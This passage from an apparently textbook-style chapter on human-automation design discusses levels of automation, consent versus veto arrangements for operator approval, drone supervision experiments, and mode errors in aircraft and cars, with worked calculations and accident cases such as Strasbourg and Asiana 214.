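Even if the lumberjack effect is real, a scale of levels may be a poor design tool. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier exchange with Kaber that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory data. They preferred to study particular workplaces and draw design principles from those.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues made a different objection in 2018. They wanted designers to start from how person and machine depend on each other. Levels of automation show who does each part of a task but leave out what each needs from the other to do it well. Kaber (2019) summarised this objection, along with other papers from the same debate, in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*.

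Suppose two autopilots plan and fly a route. One shows the next turn before making it and lets the pilots drag a waypoint to a new position, while the other shows only that it is on. Both would count as supervisory control, level 9 on Endsley and Kaber's scale, but the first would have given the crew at Cali a much better chance of catching the turn towards Romeo.

Johnson and his colleagues called their alternative coactive design. The designer lists the steps of a task and asks who could perform each step and who could help. The designer then works out what each party must be able to see, predict and influence in the other's work. The answers lead directly to interface requirements, which a numbered level of automation does not provide.

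Endsley replied in 2018 that levels remain useful but that designers need a broader model, and she offered her human-autonomy system oversight model, in which the level is one of several influences. This concedes a good deal, because if the interface can make one level 9 system far safer than another, a designer cannot choose between them by level alone. But she is also right that the level still matters. No display would have given participants in the 1999 experiment practice at clearing targets by hand while a machine cleared them.

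Kaber proposed that designers use levels of automation when they first sketch a system, to list the feasible ways of dividing the work and consider their likely effects. They would use coactive design later, when they work out the details, test prototypes and revise the system in use. Another contributor, Neelam Naikar, objected that levels describe who does what at one moment, when it is more useful to ask who could do it as conditions change. This distinction matters most for systems that shift tasks between person and machine during work.

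Levels of automation also give people from different professions a common vocabulary. *Designing by Degree*, a conference paper on human-automation teams, adds descriptive names to an eight-level NASA scale so that engineers, commanders and policy-makers can discuss the same design. The paper criticizes many existing scales for fitting poorly with the decision-making models that people use to divide responsibility.

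### Finding the failure rate at which the choice changes

A designer choosing between two degrees of automation can compare their expected losses. For example, a water-treatment plant might have software that diagnoses equipment faults. In the lower-degree design, the operator reads the diagnosis and chooses the response. In the higher-degree design, the software also chooses the response and carries it out while the operator monitors. The table gives invented figures for the minutes of production lost per fault.

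| | Lower degree: operator responds | Higher degree: software responds |
|---|---|---|
| Software is right | 10 | 5 |
| Software is wrong | 55 | 300 |

The higher-degree design saves 5 minutes when the software is right. When the software is wrong, the operator notices late and has to work out what it has already done, which takes an extra 245 minutes.

If *p* is the proportion of faults that the software gets wrong, the expected loss per fault is:

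- Lower degree: 10(1 − *p*) + 55*p* = 10 + 45*p*
- Higher degree: 5(1 − *p*) + 300*p* = 5 + 295*p*

The two designs lose the same amount of time when 5 = 250*p*, so the break-even failure rate is 0.02, or one fault in 50. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, the higher-degree design loses about 8 minutes per fault and the lower-degree design about 10.5. At 5%, the higher-degree design loses about 20 minutes and the lower-degree design about 12.

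In general, the break-even rate is the routine saving divided by the sum of the routine saving and the extra loss from a failure, which here is 5 ÷ (5 + 245). The dispute over the lumberjack effect is about that extra loss. If Jamieson and Skraaning's result applied to this plant and the operators handled failures equally well in both designs, the extra loss would be zero and the higher-degree design would be better at any failure rate below 100%.

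The automation conundrum could cancel the benefit of more reliable software. Suppose engineers improve the software until it is wrong only once in 200 faults. If the other figures in the calculation stay the same, the higher-degree design is now clearly better. But operators may watch more reliable software less closely, so each remaining failure may take up more time. If the time lost per failure in the higher-degree design rose from 300 minutes to 1,050, the break-even rate would fall to one in 200 and that design would no longer have an advantage.

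The designer can also try to make failures less harmful without reducing the automation. NASA slides on the lumberjack effect recommend transparency for this purpose because it supports situation awareness. If a better display helped operators catch errors sooner and halved the higher-degree design's time lost per failure to 150 minutes, the break-even rate would rise from 2% to 5%.

The numbers for such a table are not available from the published research, since the 2014 meta-analysis is based on ranks. The designer has to estimate them in a simulator, with failures that the operators do not expect. The failure rate is also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that it is below 2%, the designer would need to see the software handle about 150 representative faults in a row without an error. Averages also do not show how bad the worst outcome could be. If a wrong response could put contaminated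 water into the supply, the plant's owners may reasonably choose the lower degree of automation even when the higher one loses less time on average.

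## Keeping people involved in decisions

Endsley's fourth principle is to keep the operator in control and in the loop. An override button gives her control, but she can only use it well if she knows that something has gone wrong. To know that, she has to take part in the task often and thoughtfully enough to keep her understanding of the situation current.

People who have the right to intervene can still be slow to do so if they don't know what is happening, as a drone simulation at MIT showed. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had twelve people supervise four drones each and measured how long the drones waited for attention. Drones sometimes waited while the operator worked on them or on another drone, but most of the waiting occurred because the operator had not realised that a drone needed attention.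 One participant left a drone circling a target for nearly five minutes before noticing that it had stopped following its plan.

Such delays limit how many machines one person can supervise. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimated that these delays reduced an operator's capacity by 36%, even when the system acted by itself unless the operator stopped it.

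### Consent, veto and goals

Suppose an operator is supervising four drones that are mapping a wildfire. The wind shifts, and the software calculates that drone 2 should leave the northern edge of the fire and cover a village to the east. A designer could involve the operator in this decision in three ways.

Under management by consent, the software displays the new route, but drone 2 stays on its old one unless the operator approves the change. She compares the proposal with what she knows before approving or rejecting it. If she is too busy with another drone to respond, drone 2 stays on its old route and doesn't map the village.

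Under management by exception, the software displays the same route with a countdown of, say, 30 seconds, during which the operator can veto the change. If she is too busy to review it, drone 2 turns east anyway.

In the remaining arrangement, the operator sets goals and the software works out the steps. Before the flight, she gives the village priority over the northern edge and sets a minimum height. When the wind shifts, the software changes the route without her approval. She has already made her main decision, and her job now is to notice when the goals no longer fit, for instance because the village has been evacuated.

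Setting goals suits operators who have no time to approve each action. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) proposes a design for managing several drones from a fighter cockpit, in which people define objectives and set priorities. But operators need to be able to change the goals during the task. Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that planning algorithms typically consider only the variables their designers identified in advance, with fixed weights.

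Consent and exception differ mainly in what happens when the operator does not respond. Let *e* be the proportion of the machine's proposals that are wrong, *D* the harm from delaying a right action and *W* the harm from carrying out a wrong one. When the operator does not respond in time, the average harm is (1 − *e*)*D* under consent and *eW* under exception. Exception is therefore better if *W*/*D* is less than (1 − *e*)/*e*. If 2% of proposals are wrong, exception is better as long as a wrong action does less than 49 times as much harm as a delay. Moving a mapping drone probably meets that condition, and firing a weapon does not. The calculation assumes that the operator responds equally often, and judges equally well, under both arrangements.

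### When consent breaks down

Requiring an operator's consent protects against bad proposals only if the operator can recognise them. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals; in others, the automation carried out a sound instruction inappropriately. Olson and Sarter also examined the effects of time pressure and display design.

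The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did worst when the problem lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and were most likely to miss such a problem when the automation did more than they expected. For example, a pilot might approve a new altitude without realising that the computer would also change the speed.

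Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor system feedback and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the system would do. A consent screen therefore needs to show all the effects of a proposal, including any that the operator did not request. Asking her to confirm the same incomplete description twice would not help.

The researchers also saw risks in planned digital links between controllers and aircraft. If pressing "accept" loads an instruction into the flight computer, the pilot no longer has to repeat it aloud and type it in. Either step might have made her notice a conflict.

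Pilots do not always want to approve automated actions. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, cites earlier research in which airline pilots generally preferred management by consent, but preferred management by exception when the workload was high, the task was complex or time was short. In Olson and Sarter's experiment, approval was least reliable under time pressure, one of the conditions in which these pilots preferred not to give it.

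### Comparing consent with veto

The MIT experiment also compared a veto with an arrangement resembling consent. Cummings and Mitchell describe the task in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* as an attack on enemy air defences. Each participant completed two 30-minute sessions with one of four displays, and three people used each display. One session contained 7 unexpected events, such as a new threat or target, and the other 13.

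The display closest to a consent design highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead and recommended asking for later deadlines. The participant decided whether to follow the advice, and armed and fired the weapons manually. With the veto display, the drones armed and fired automatically unless the participant stopped them during a warning of up to 30 seconds. With the other two displays, which showed the schedule as a table or a timeline, the participant made the decisions and fired the weapons.

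In the busier session, people with the veto display scored higher than those who received recommendations (p = 0.032). The recommendations seem to have distracted people from more urgent work. Participants tried to fix possible problems far ahead, although predictions for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less certain than those for the next five minutes.

The veto group also tended to understand the current situation better (p = 0.084), probably because they had more time to look around, but they destroyed more wrong targets than the groups with recommendations or the plain timeline. A wrong target was typically one that headquarters had cancelled in a chat message. Cummings and Mitchell suspected that the veto group had trusted the computer to fire and had not checked its targets against the latest orders.

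That explanation is plausible but weakly supported. People using the table, who fired every weapon themselves, also destroyed more wrong targets than the two middle groups, so overwork may cause the same error. The whole experiment had only eight wrong strikes, and the differences between displays were not statistically significant. The recommendation and veto displays also automated different parts of the job, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of asking for consent.

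Reynolds compared consent and exception more directly in a drone simulator, using pilots, air traffic controllers and people with a human factors background. He found no significant differences in performance, workload or situation awareness. In 2002, Heath Ruff and colleagues had found that consent worked better than either exception or manual control. Cummings and Mitchell report that a follow-up study by Ruff's team found no difference, but Reynolds reports that it found another advantage for consent.

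These studies do not show that either arrangement is better in general, so the choice depends largely on how much harm a wrong action could do. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that management by exception might be unacceptable for releasing weapons, even if it gave better overall performance, but suitable for reconnaissance. Mitchell and colleagues describe the US Army's Patriot missile system as often running in a similar veto mode. During the Iraq war, the system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

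### Why long queues reduce awareness

An operator can also lose track of a plan that she made herself. Suppose she programs six moves for a drone, one every five minutes. While entering the moves, she has to think about the fire, the wind and the other aircraft. The drone can then complete each move without her looking at any of these again, so her understanding may be out of date by the time the drone acts.

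The longer the queue, the greater the risk that something will happen that should change the plan. If the chance of such an event is 5% in any five minutes, the chance of at least one in half an hour is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). As with batch processing, the operator may also lose track of how much of the plan the machine has completed.

Planning ahead can still reduce an operator's workload later. A pilot who programs an approach during a quiet part of the flight, for example, has less to do near the airport. A designer can keep this benefit by attaching conditions to the plan. A drone might fly to a ridge at 14:20 only if the wind is still below a set speed, and otherwise hold its position and prompt the operator for a decision. The display should also show the next few moves so that the operator can check them against new information.

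### Sharing control or trading it

In traded control, the person and the machine take turns performing the task, as when a car steers itself until it signals the driver to take over. In shared control, they perform it at the same time, as when a car nudges the steering wheel while the driver steers.

The argument for shared control is that the driver keeps steering, so she does not have to regain her awareness of the road at a handover. She also stays in practice and can feel through the wheel when the automation is steering in a different direction. Under traded control, where she and the automation take turns steering, she may not notice the difference until she has to take over.

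*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an experiment that gives this argument some support. Operators switched between the camera views of two drones, either by a direct cut or by a gradual transition through a wide overview of the area. One version of the gradual transition was fully automatic, and in another the operator steered the overview and chose when to zoom in. The results favoured the gradual transition and suggested that the operator should control the overview, but Ruff and Calhoun noted that a longer automatic overview might work equally well.

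Endsley and Kaber's results on generating options suggest that sharing a task with a machine works less well when the person has to compare the machine's ideas with her own. With shared steering, a driver can respond to a nudge without making that comparison. But she may not notice how much the machine is contributing, so she may be unprepared when the help stops.

### Rubber-stamping and unnecessary delay

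Critics of mandatory human approval argue that it often becomes rubber-stamping. If nearly every proposal is right, the operator learns that approving is the quickest way to get on with her work, as also happens with permission prompts in software agents. The organisation can then hold her responsible for decisions she barely considered.

The other common objection is that a person who does check carefully may slow down a system that makes better decisions. In an experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people took longer to plan drone routes when they had more automation, because they spent time verifying an imperfect aid. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that when a machine is more accurate than a person, the two together tend to be less accurate than the machine alone.

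Both objections apply most strongly when the operator must approve everything. Suppose a system makes 200 proposals per shift and the operator spends 10 seconds on each, or about 33 minutes in total. If only eight of the proposals could cause serious harm, she could spend about four minutes on each of those in the same time. The designer should therefore require consent only for consequential choices.

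Consequential choices can be hard to identify in advance. Selecting a beacon is routine on most flights, but at Cali it turned the aircraft towards the Romeo beacon. A rule based on the type of command would not have flagged this, but one based on the command's effect, such as asking for confirmation of any large unexpected turn, might have. Consequential choices may also be rare, and an operator who makes one decision every two hours will have lost track of much of the situation by the time she is asked. She needs a regular part in the task between those decisions, such as updating the goals or sharing control.

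### A procedure for placing decision points

A designer can place decision points by taking each action that the machine might perform and working through these steps:

1. Describe the action by its effects. "Send drone 2 over the village at 100 metres" is more useful than "update route".
2. Check reversibility. Find out whether someone can undo the action, and how long they have before the harm becomes permanent.
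3. Estimate the consequence of a wrong action and of a delayed one.
4. Compare the time available with the time a person needs to understand the situation, which is usually much longer than the time she needs to press a button. If there is too little time, move her decision earlier by letting her set limits or goals in advance.
5. Ask what the person knows that the machine does not. If she has no additional information and no better judgement, her approval adds little, and an independent automatic check may be more useful.
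6. Choose the arrangement. Use consent for serious or irreversible actions when she has enough time and information to judge them. Use exception when a wrong action is easy to undo and a delay would be costly. Let the machine handle minor actions within the operator's goals.

The table applies the procedure to an invented firefighting system whose drones can also drop fire retardant.

| Action | Reversible? | Harm if wrong | Time to decide | What the operator may know | Arrangement |
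|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust height slightly for a clearer picture | Yes | Slight | Minutes | Nothing extra | Machine acts within set limits |
| Move a drone to the village | Yes, within minutes | Temporary gap in the map | Minutes | Whether the village is empty | Exception |
| Avoid a helicopter | Yes | Possible collision | Seconds | Nothing she can use in time | Machine acts at once under rules set before the flight |
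| Drop retardant | No | Possible injury to people below | Minutes | Where ground crews are, from the radio | Consent |

The designer should then check how the decision points work together. If several requests could arrive at once, some should move earlier or become goals. Closely linked steps should normally use similar arrangements. Ruff and Calhoun report that people who assigned tasks to drones and then planned the drones' routes worked faster when the two steps had similar levels of automation. The designer should also include some wrong proposals in simulator trials and count how many the operators stop. If operators approve most of the wrong proposals, the consent step is not providing the protection that justified the delay.

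## Limiting modes and making mode changes noticeable

An operator who takes part in every important decision can still act wrongly if she misjudges which mode the automation is in. Suppose a driver believes her car is steering itself and takes her hands off the wheel to open a bottle of water. If the car is only controlling its speed, it will drift out of its lane. This is a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. Three of Endsley's principles are meant to prevent such errors: limiting the number of modes, keeping the system's behaviour consistent across them and making mode changes salient.

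*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode problems to operators misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the system behaves in it, and being unable to predict that behaviour. These causes correspond roughly to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. A clearer label on the display mainly prevents misidentification, while fewer and more consistent modes also make the system easier to understand and predict.

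### How modes multiply

Designers tend to add functions one at a time, and each new function that can be on or off doubles the number of possible combinations. Take an invented car with four such functions:

- Speed control holds a set speed.
- Distance keeping slows the car behind slower traffic.
- Lane centring steers the car along its lane.
- Hands-free driving switches off the alarm that otherwise sounds when the driver lets go of the wheel.

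Four functions give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, but the car doesn't need all of them. Distance keeping works by adjusting the set speed, so it cannot run without speed control. This removes four combinations and leaves 12. Hands-free driving makes sense only when the car is both steering and keeping its distance, which removes another five and leaves seven. On an empty road, speed control behaves the same with or without distance keeping, so the designer joins the two functions, leaving five combinations. Finally, suppose few drivers want the car to steer while they control the speed themselves. Dropping that combination leaves four modes.

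The designer then marks every change of mode that can happen without a command from the driver.

| Mode | Speed and distance | Lane centring | Hands-free | Changes without a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Off | Off | Off | None |
| Cruise | On | Off | Off | To manual if dirt blocks the radar; to assisted when lane markings reappear |
| Assisted | On | On | Off | To cruise if the camera loses the lane markings; to manual if dirt blocks the radar |
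| Hands-free | On | On | On | To assisted where the mapped road ends; to cruise if the camera loses the lane markings; to manual if dirt blocks the radar |

Sixteen modes would allow 240 mode changes (16 × 15), while four allow 12. In this car, seven of those 12 can happen without a command. The easiest of these seven to remove is the change from cruise to assisted, because the designer can make the driver press a button to restart lane centring. The car can then reduce its share of the work, but only the driver can increase it. Changes from hands-free to cruise or manual most need a warning, because the driver's hands may be off the wheel when the car stops steering.

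Airliners have many more modes than this car. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, count at least five ways for a pilot to change altitude with a flight management system. The system can also change mode by itself when it reaches a target, such as a selected altitude, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits.

Designers may be able to find troublesome mode changes by analysing the software. Gawron reports that Vakil and Hansman counted the independent paths through the automation of four Boeing airliners, from the 727 to the 777. The logic for changing modes was extremely complex by this measure. The 93 pilots the researchers surveyed identified the same mode changes as problematic.

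### What pilots knew about their modes

Sarter and Woods studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300 in the early 1990s. An earlier survey by Earl Wiener had found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft were still sometimes surprised by its automation, and about 20% said they did not understand some of its modes and features. To find out what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline.

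The 135 replies included 28 reports of mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. In most of these, the pilot had told the aircraft to climb or descend at a chosen rate. If that rate took the airspeed too far from its target range, the system switched to another mode to correct the speed, and the rate of climb or descent could change dramatically. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply. The survey is therefore better evidence of the kinds of surprise pilots experienced than of how common they were.

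Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots in a simulator on a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for the airline, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern.

The pilots did much worse on questions that depended on knowing the mode. Before take-off, the instructor asked each of the 20 pilots how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, pushes the thrust levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen described a procedure that left it connected. One of the four who did disconnect it thought this was just the standard procedure and didn't know why it mattered. Only five pilots expected both mode labels that appear during the take-off run.

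The pilots were describing how they would handle an emergency rather than handling one, and a few said they would have held the levers back by hand. But some pilots who could explain the autothrottle's behaviour in the debriefing had not used that knowledge when asked what they would do. Sarter and Woods called such knowledge "inert" and argued that training should have pilots practise using what they know in realistic situations. They also blamed the displays, because pilots had to work out what the automation was doing from labels spread across several instruments.

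These findings are more than thirty years old, but Gawron quotes a working group on flight-deck automation that reported in 2013 that autopilot mode confusion errors "continue to occur".

### One control with two meanings

Mode errors can occur only on a machine in which the same action has different effects at different times. Sarter and Woods quote the psychologist Donald Norman's point that errors become more likely when designers "change the rules" from one mode to the next. Under Endsley's principle of consistency, designers should keep the rules the same across modes.

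On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 was descending towards Strasbourg when it hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Pilots set the A320's descent by turning a knob and reading a number in a small window. The number was an angle in one mode and a vertical speed in another. According to Gawron, the crew set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they needed an angle of 3.3 degrees. The window showed 3.3 degrees as −3.3 and 3,300 feet per minute as −33. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft was descending roughly four times as fast as it should have been.

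The French investigators could not prove how the crew set the wrong rate. They thought the pilots had either confused the two modes or selected the wrong number. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed in four digits, as −3300. This made the two settings look different, but the same knob still controlled both, so a pilot who turned it without checking the window could still make the same error.

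Sarter and Woods describe a less visible inconsistency that contributed to an A320 crash at Bangalore in 1990. In the aircraft's open descent mode, the engines went to idle and the automation ignored any altitude limits the crew had programmed. One of the three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. The pilot probably did not realise the aircraft was that close, so did not expect the selection to change the mode. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but with the engines at idle it was too late to recover.

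A designer can look for such traps by making a table with a row for each control and a column for each mode, and writing in each cell what the control does. Any row whose entries differ is a possible source of mode errors. In the invented car, pressing the brake could return the car to manual in every mode. This would be harder to arrange if the designer had kept lane centring as a separate mode, since drivers might then expect the car to keep steering after they braked.

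Consistency sometimes has to give way to safety. A driver in hands-free mode may press the brake before she has taken hold of the wheel, so the car should continue steering until she does. It is also reasonable for the 737 to change modes to protect its airspeed, because holding the pilot's selected rate of climb could make the aircraft stall. In both cases the automation needs to announce what it is doing, since the operator has good reason to expect something else.

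### An automation state the crew misunderstood

The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 shows how a correct mode label can fail to inform the people reading it. On 6 July 2013, the Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying selected a mode he expected to help the aircraft descend, but the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft started to climb towards it. The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

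This put the autothrottle into a state labelled HOLD, in which it left the levers where they were and no longer controlled the airspeed. The pilot thought it would still maintain the speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD, and the speed fell more than 30 knots below its target of 137 knots. The aircraft struck the sea wall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

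The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crew had mismanaged the descent, monitored the airspeed poorly and been too slow to abandon the landing. It also found that the pilot had unintentionally switched off automatic speed control. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, and inadequate descriptions of both systems in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training.

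A brighter HOLD label might have caught a pilot's eye, but a pilot who misunderstood the system could easily have thought it meant that the autothrottle was holding the speed. A label such as "speed not controlled" would have made it clear that the crew had to control the speed themselves. Crews also have safeguards other than mode displays. In this accident, the airspeed indicator was working and showed the speed falling.

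### Why people miss small changes of text

Airline pilots read the current modes from the flight mode annunciator, a row of short labels at the top of the main flight display. When a mode changes, one label replaces another. A pilot who is looking at the label may see the change, but one who looks a few seconds later can detect it only by remembering the previous label.

Randall Mumaw, Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight with several difficult automation events. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes the automation made by itself. Sometimes they noticed a label but did not think through what it meant for the aircraft.

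Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that eye-tracking alone cannot show that a pilot knows the mode. They add that a pilot may know something without having looked at the display that shows it. They recommend combining eye-tracking with other evidence, such as what pilots report and how they use the controls.

A signal placed where pilots already look may work better than a label they have to seek out. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) tested a green border around the flight information that a mode change affects, such as the speed. The border reduced pilots' perceived workload and increased their situation awareness. Pilots check the speed every few seconds anyway, so they don't need to remember to look for the border. At San Francisco, a display of this kind could have shown the pilots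 that the automation was no longer controlling their speed.

### Vibration and sound

Signals that people feel or hear can reach them wherever they are looking. In *Good vibrations*, Sklar and Sarter (1999) compared three ways of telling pilots about unexpected changes in an automated cockpit system. One group received only visual signals, another a vibration on the arm, and a third both. The pilots also had other visual tasks to do in the simulator.

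Both groups that felt vibrations detected more of the uncommanded mode changes and responded faster. The vibrations did not interfere with the visual tasks, and these tasks did not make the vibrations less effective. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* reports that the pilots with vibrations noticed nearly every change. They responded to one event in about two seconds, compared with five for pilots who had only visual signals. For most other events, they were about one second faster.

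The pilots sometimes missed a vibration while using that arm, for example to move the controls. Sarter also warned that the ordinary shaking of an aircraft might mask the signal. A simple buzz carries little information, so it works best as a prompt to look at a display that explains the change.

*Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 103 publications and found that most displays still identified the mode in words, often with icons. Sound, vibration and light usually supplemented the visual display. In noisy cockpits, designers reserved sound for critical situations. The review also found no common vocabulary for modes, even within a single field.

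Designers have good reason not to add a sound or vibration to every mode change. If a car buzzed each time the driver switched on cruise control, she would learn to ignore the buzz, even when it meant the car had stopped steering. Designers should reserve the strongest signals for changes that the driver did not command and that require her to act at once.

### Rules for showing modes and mode changes

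An operator needs to know the current mode, any upcoming change, and who or what caused the last change. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) recommends that the system clearly indicate its state and upcoming changes, and report when the conditions for an expected change are not met. The following rules combine this advice with evidence from cockpits and cars.

The label for the current mode should describe what the operator still has to do. For example, "You are steering" is more useful than "lane system standby". The label should be close to the information that the mode affects and readable in one short glance.

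**The system should announce mode changes in advance when it can predict them.** The announcement should give the next mode, the reason and the time remaining. The system should also report when an expected change does not occur. Barshi believes that this kind of failure contributed to the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983. The crew probably did not realise that their Boeing 747 had stayed in heading mode, which holds a compass direction, instead of changing to the mode that follows the programmed route. The aircraft strayed into Soviet airspace and a fighter shot it down.

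**The display should state the cause of a mode change and keep it visible.** A driver who sees "Lane markings lost" knows that the car may be able to steer again further on, and one who sees "You braked" knows that nothing is wrong. The cause matters even more when two people share a system, because one may not have seen what the other selected. Sarter and Woods suggest a display that shows recent instructions, the system's recent behaviour and what it is expected to do next. This forecast depends on assumptions that may prove wrong, since later events can change the mode again.

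**Match the signal to the urgency.** For the invented car, the rules might produce the following messages.

| Change | Message beforehand | Message afterwards | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes in cruise | None | Manual: you control speed and steering. You braked. | Display only |
| Mapped road ends in hands-free | Hold the wheel within 30 seconds: mapped road ends | Assisted: keep your hands on the wheel. Mapped road ended. | Chime and seat vibration until she holds the wheel |
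| Camera loses lane markings in hands-free | None, unless the car can predict it | Cruise: steer now. Lane markings lost. | Immediate alarm and seat vibration |
| Dirt blocks the radar in cruise | None | Manual: you control speed and steering. Radar blocked. | Chime |

No message can correct the weakness in the third row. If the car stops steering at the moment it loses the lane markings, the driver has to notice the alarm, understand it and take hold of the wheel while the car drifts. The designer should either enable the automation to steer for several more seconds without markings or not offer hands-free driving.

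A designer can also have the system block actions that make no sense in the current mode. Sarter and Woods point out that this works only if each intention has just one valid action or if the system can infer what the operator wants. Otherwise the system will have to question almost everything she does and may interrupt her at a bad moment. The car's hands-off alarm avoids this problem because letting go of the wheel is never right in cruise or assisted mode.

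These rules cover which mode the automation is in. What it does within that mode needs feedback of its own.

### Cars with several driving systems

Cars have more modes now than when Endsley applied her checklist to a Tesla in 2017. SAE International, an engineering body, classifies driving automation by level. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises it. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person behind the wheel can do something else until the car signals her to take over.

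Plum and Shi (2025) point out in *Raising Awareness for Confusion* that one car can now offer both levels, and that some level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel. A driver with her hands in her lap may therefore have to watch the road in one mode but be free to read her email in another, although the car behaves much the same in both. She needs to know which mode is active and what each mode requires of her.

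Some cars have made the active mode hard to see. In *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, Carsten and Martens (2018) examined several models, including the Volvo S90 and Mercedes E-Class, where a steering-wheel symbol changed from green to grey when lane centring was on but not working properly. Without a sound to signal the change, a driver watching the road would probably learn of it only when the car began to drift. Tesla's more detailed display of surrounding vehicles and lane markings might build trust, but it also gave drivers a reason to look away from the road.

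Descriptive names and short reminders can help people understand their role. In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) showed 37 people videos of the displays for seven driving systems. One group saw descriptive names, such as "Assisted Mode hands-off", and, for most of the systems, a reminder of what the driver had to do. The other group saw marketing-style names, such as "Pilot Cruise", and no reminders.

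| Measure | Names and reminders | Marketing names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the person's role | 73% | 50% |
| Correct answers about who does the driving | 68% | 53% |
| Correct answers about which activities are allowed | 53% | 44% |
| People who put all the names in order of automation | 6 of 19 | 0 of 18 |

All the differences in the table were statistically significant except the one in answers about permitted activities, such as watching a film or taking a nap (p = 0.186). The advantage seemed particularly large for the hands-off level 2 system, probably because people find it odd to still be responsible for driving when they do not have to hold the wheel.

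The experiment cannot separate the effect of the names from that of the reminders. The descriptive names were also in German, the language of the study, while the marketing names were in English, as they often are in Germany. The participants were watching videos and had nothing else to attend to. Even with the better displays, they gave wrong answers about their own role more than a quarter of the time, so a car maker should not rely on labels alone to help drivers tell such similar modes apart.

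Measuring mode awareness on the road is harder. Plum and Shi give the example of a driver who answers a text message while using a level 2 system. She may believe the car is in a mode that allows this, or know that it isn't and text anyway. A clearer display would help only in the first case. A driver who is confused about the mode may also behave correctly by luck or in response to a prompt. Plum and Shi therefore recommend combining several measures. Most of the studies in the 2021 review took place in simulators or laboratories, and only one, a six-month study of Tesla drivers, followed people over a long period of ordinary use.

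### What removing modes costs

Designers add modes because people have uses for them. In *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods accept that having many functions lets people deal with different circumstances, but they argue that this flexibility also requires people to know more, choose among the modes and keep track of which one is active.

Experts gain the most from that flexibility. In the simulator study, pilots with more experience of the automation were better at choosing a mode for the situation. Less experienced pilots tended to use one mode for almost everything, even when another would have worked better. A designer who watched only the less experienced pilots might conclude that the other modes were unnecessary. However, professional pilots also complained about having too many ways to do the same task, in ten of the reports from the survey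 of 737 pilots.

Gawron summarises a 1998 Australian survey in which pilots did not consider the level of automation excessive, but reported difficulty selecting and keeping track of modes. They also reported entering false data to make the automation do what they wanted. If a designer removes a mode that experts need, the experts may use similar workarounds, and the display will then show a plan that nobody intends to follow.

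The invented car also loses some useful functions. Because its speed control is joined to distance keeping, a driver with snow on her radar has no cruise control at all, although plain speed control would still work. But if the car switched to plain speed control by itself, a driver who was used to it slowing behind other traffic might run into the car ahead. The designer could keep plain speed control but have it turn on only when the driver deliberately selects it, with a message that the car will not slow for traffic.

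Another compromise is to let operators make choices before the busy period. A driver could choose her following distance and whether she wants lane centring before setting off, and the car would then offer only the modes that fit. She would keep most of the flexibility and have fewer modes to track on the road. This works less well for pilots, who may have to change plans several times during an approach, and it could confuse people who share a car and use different settings.

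A mode is worth keeping if it does something useful that no other mode can and its users will need it often enough to remember how it behaves. An emergency mode may be used too rarely for that and still be essential. The designer then has to plan regular practice, since many of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment could not apply what they had learned about aborting a take-off, which they rarely had to do.

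## Making automation report its actions and limits

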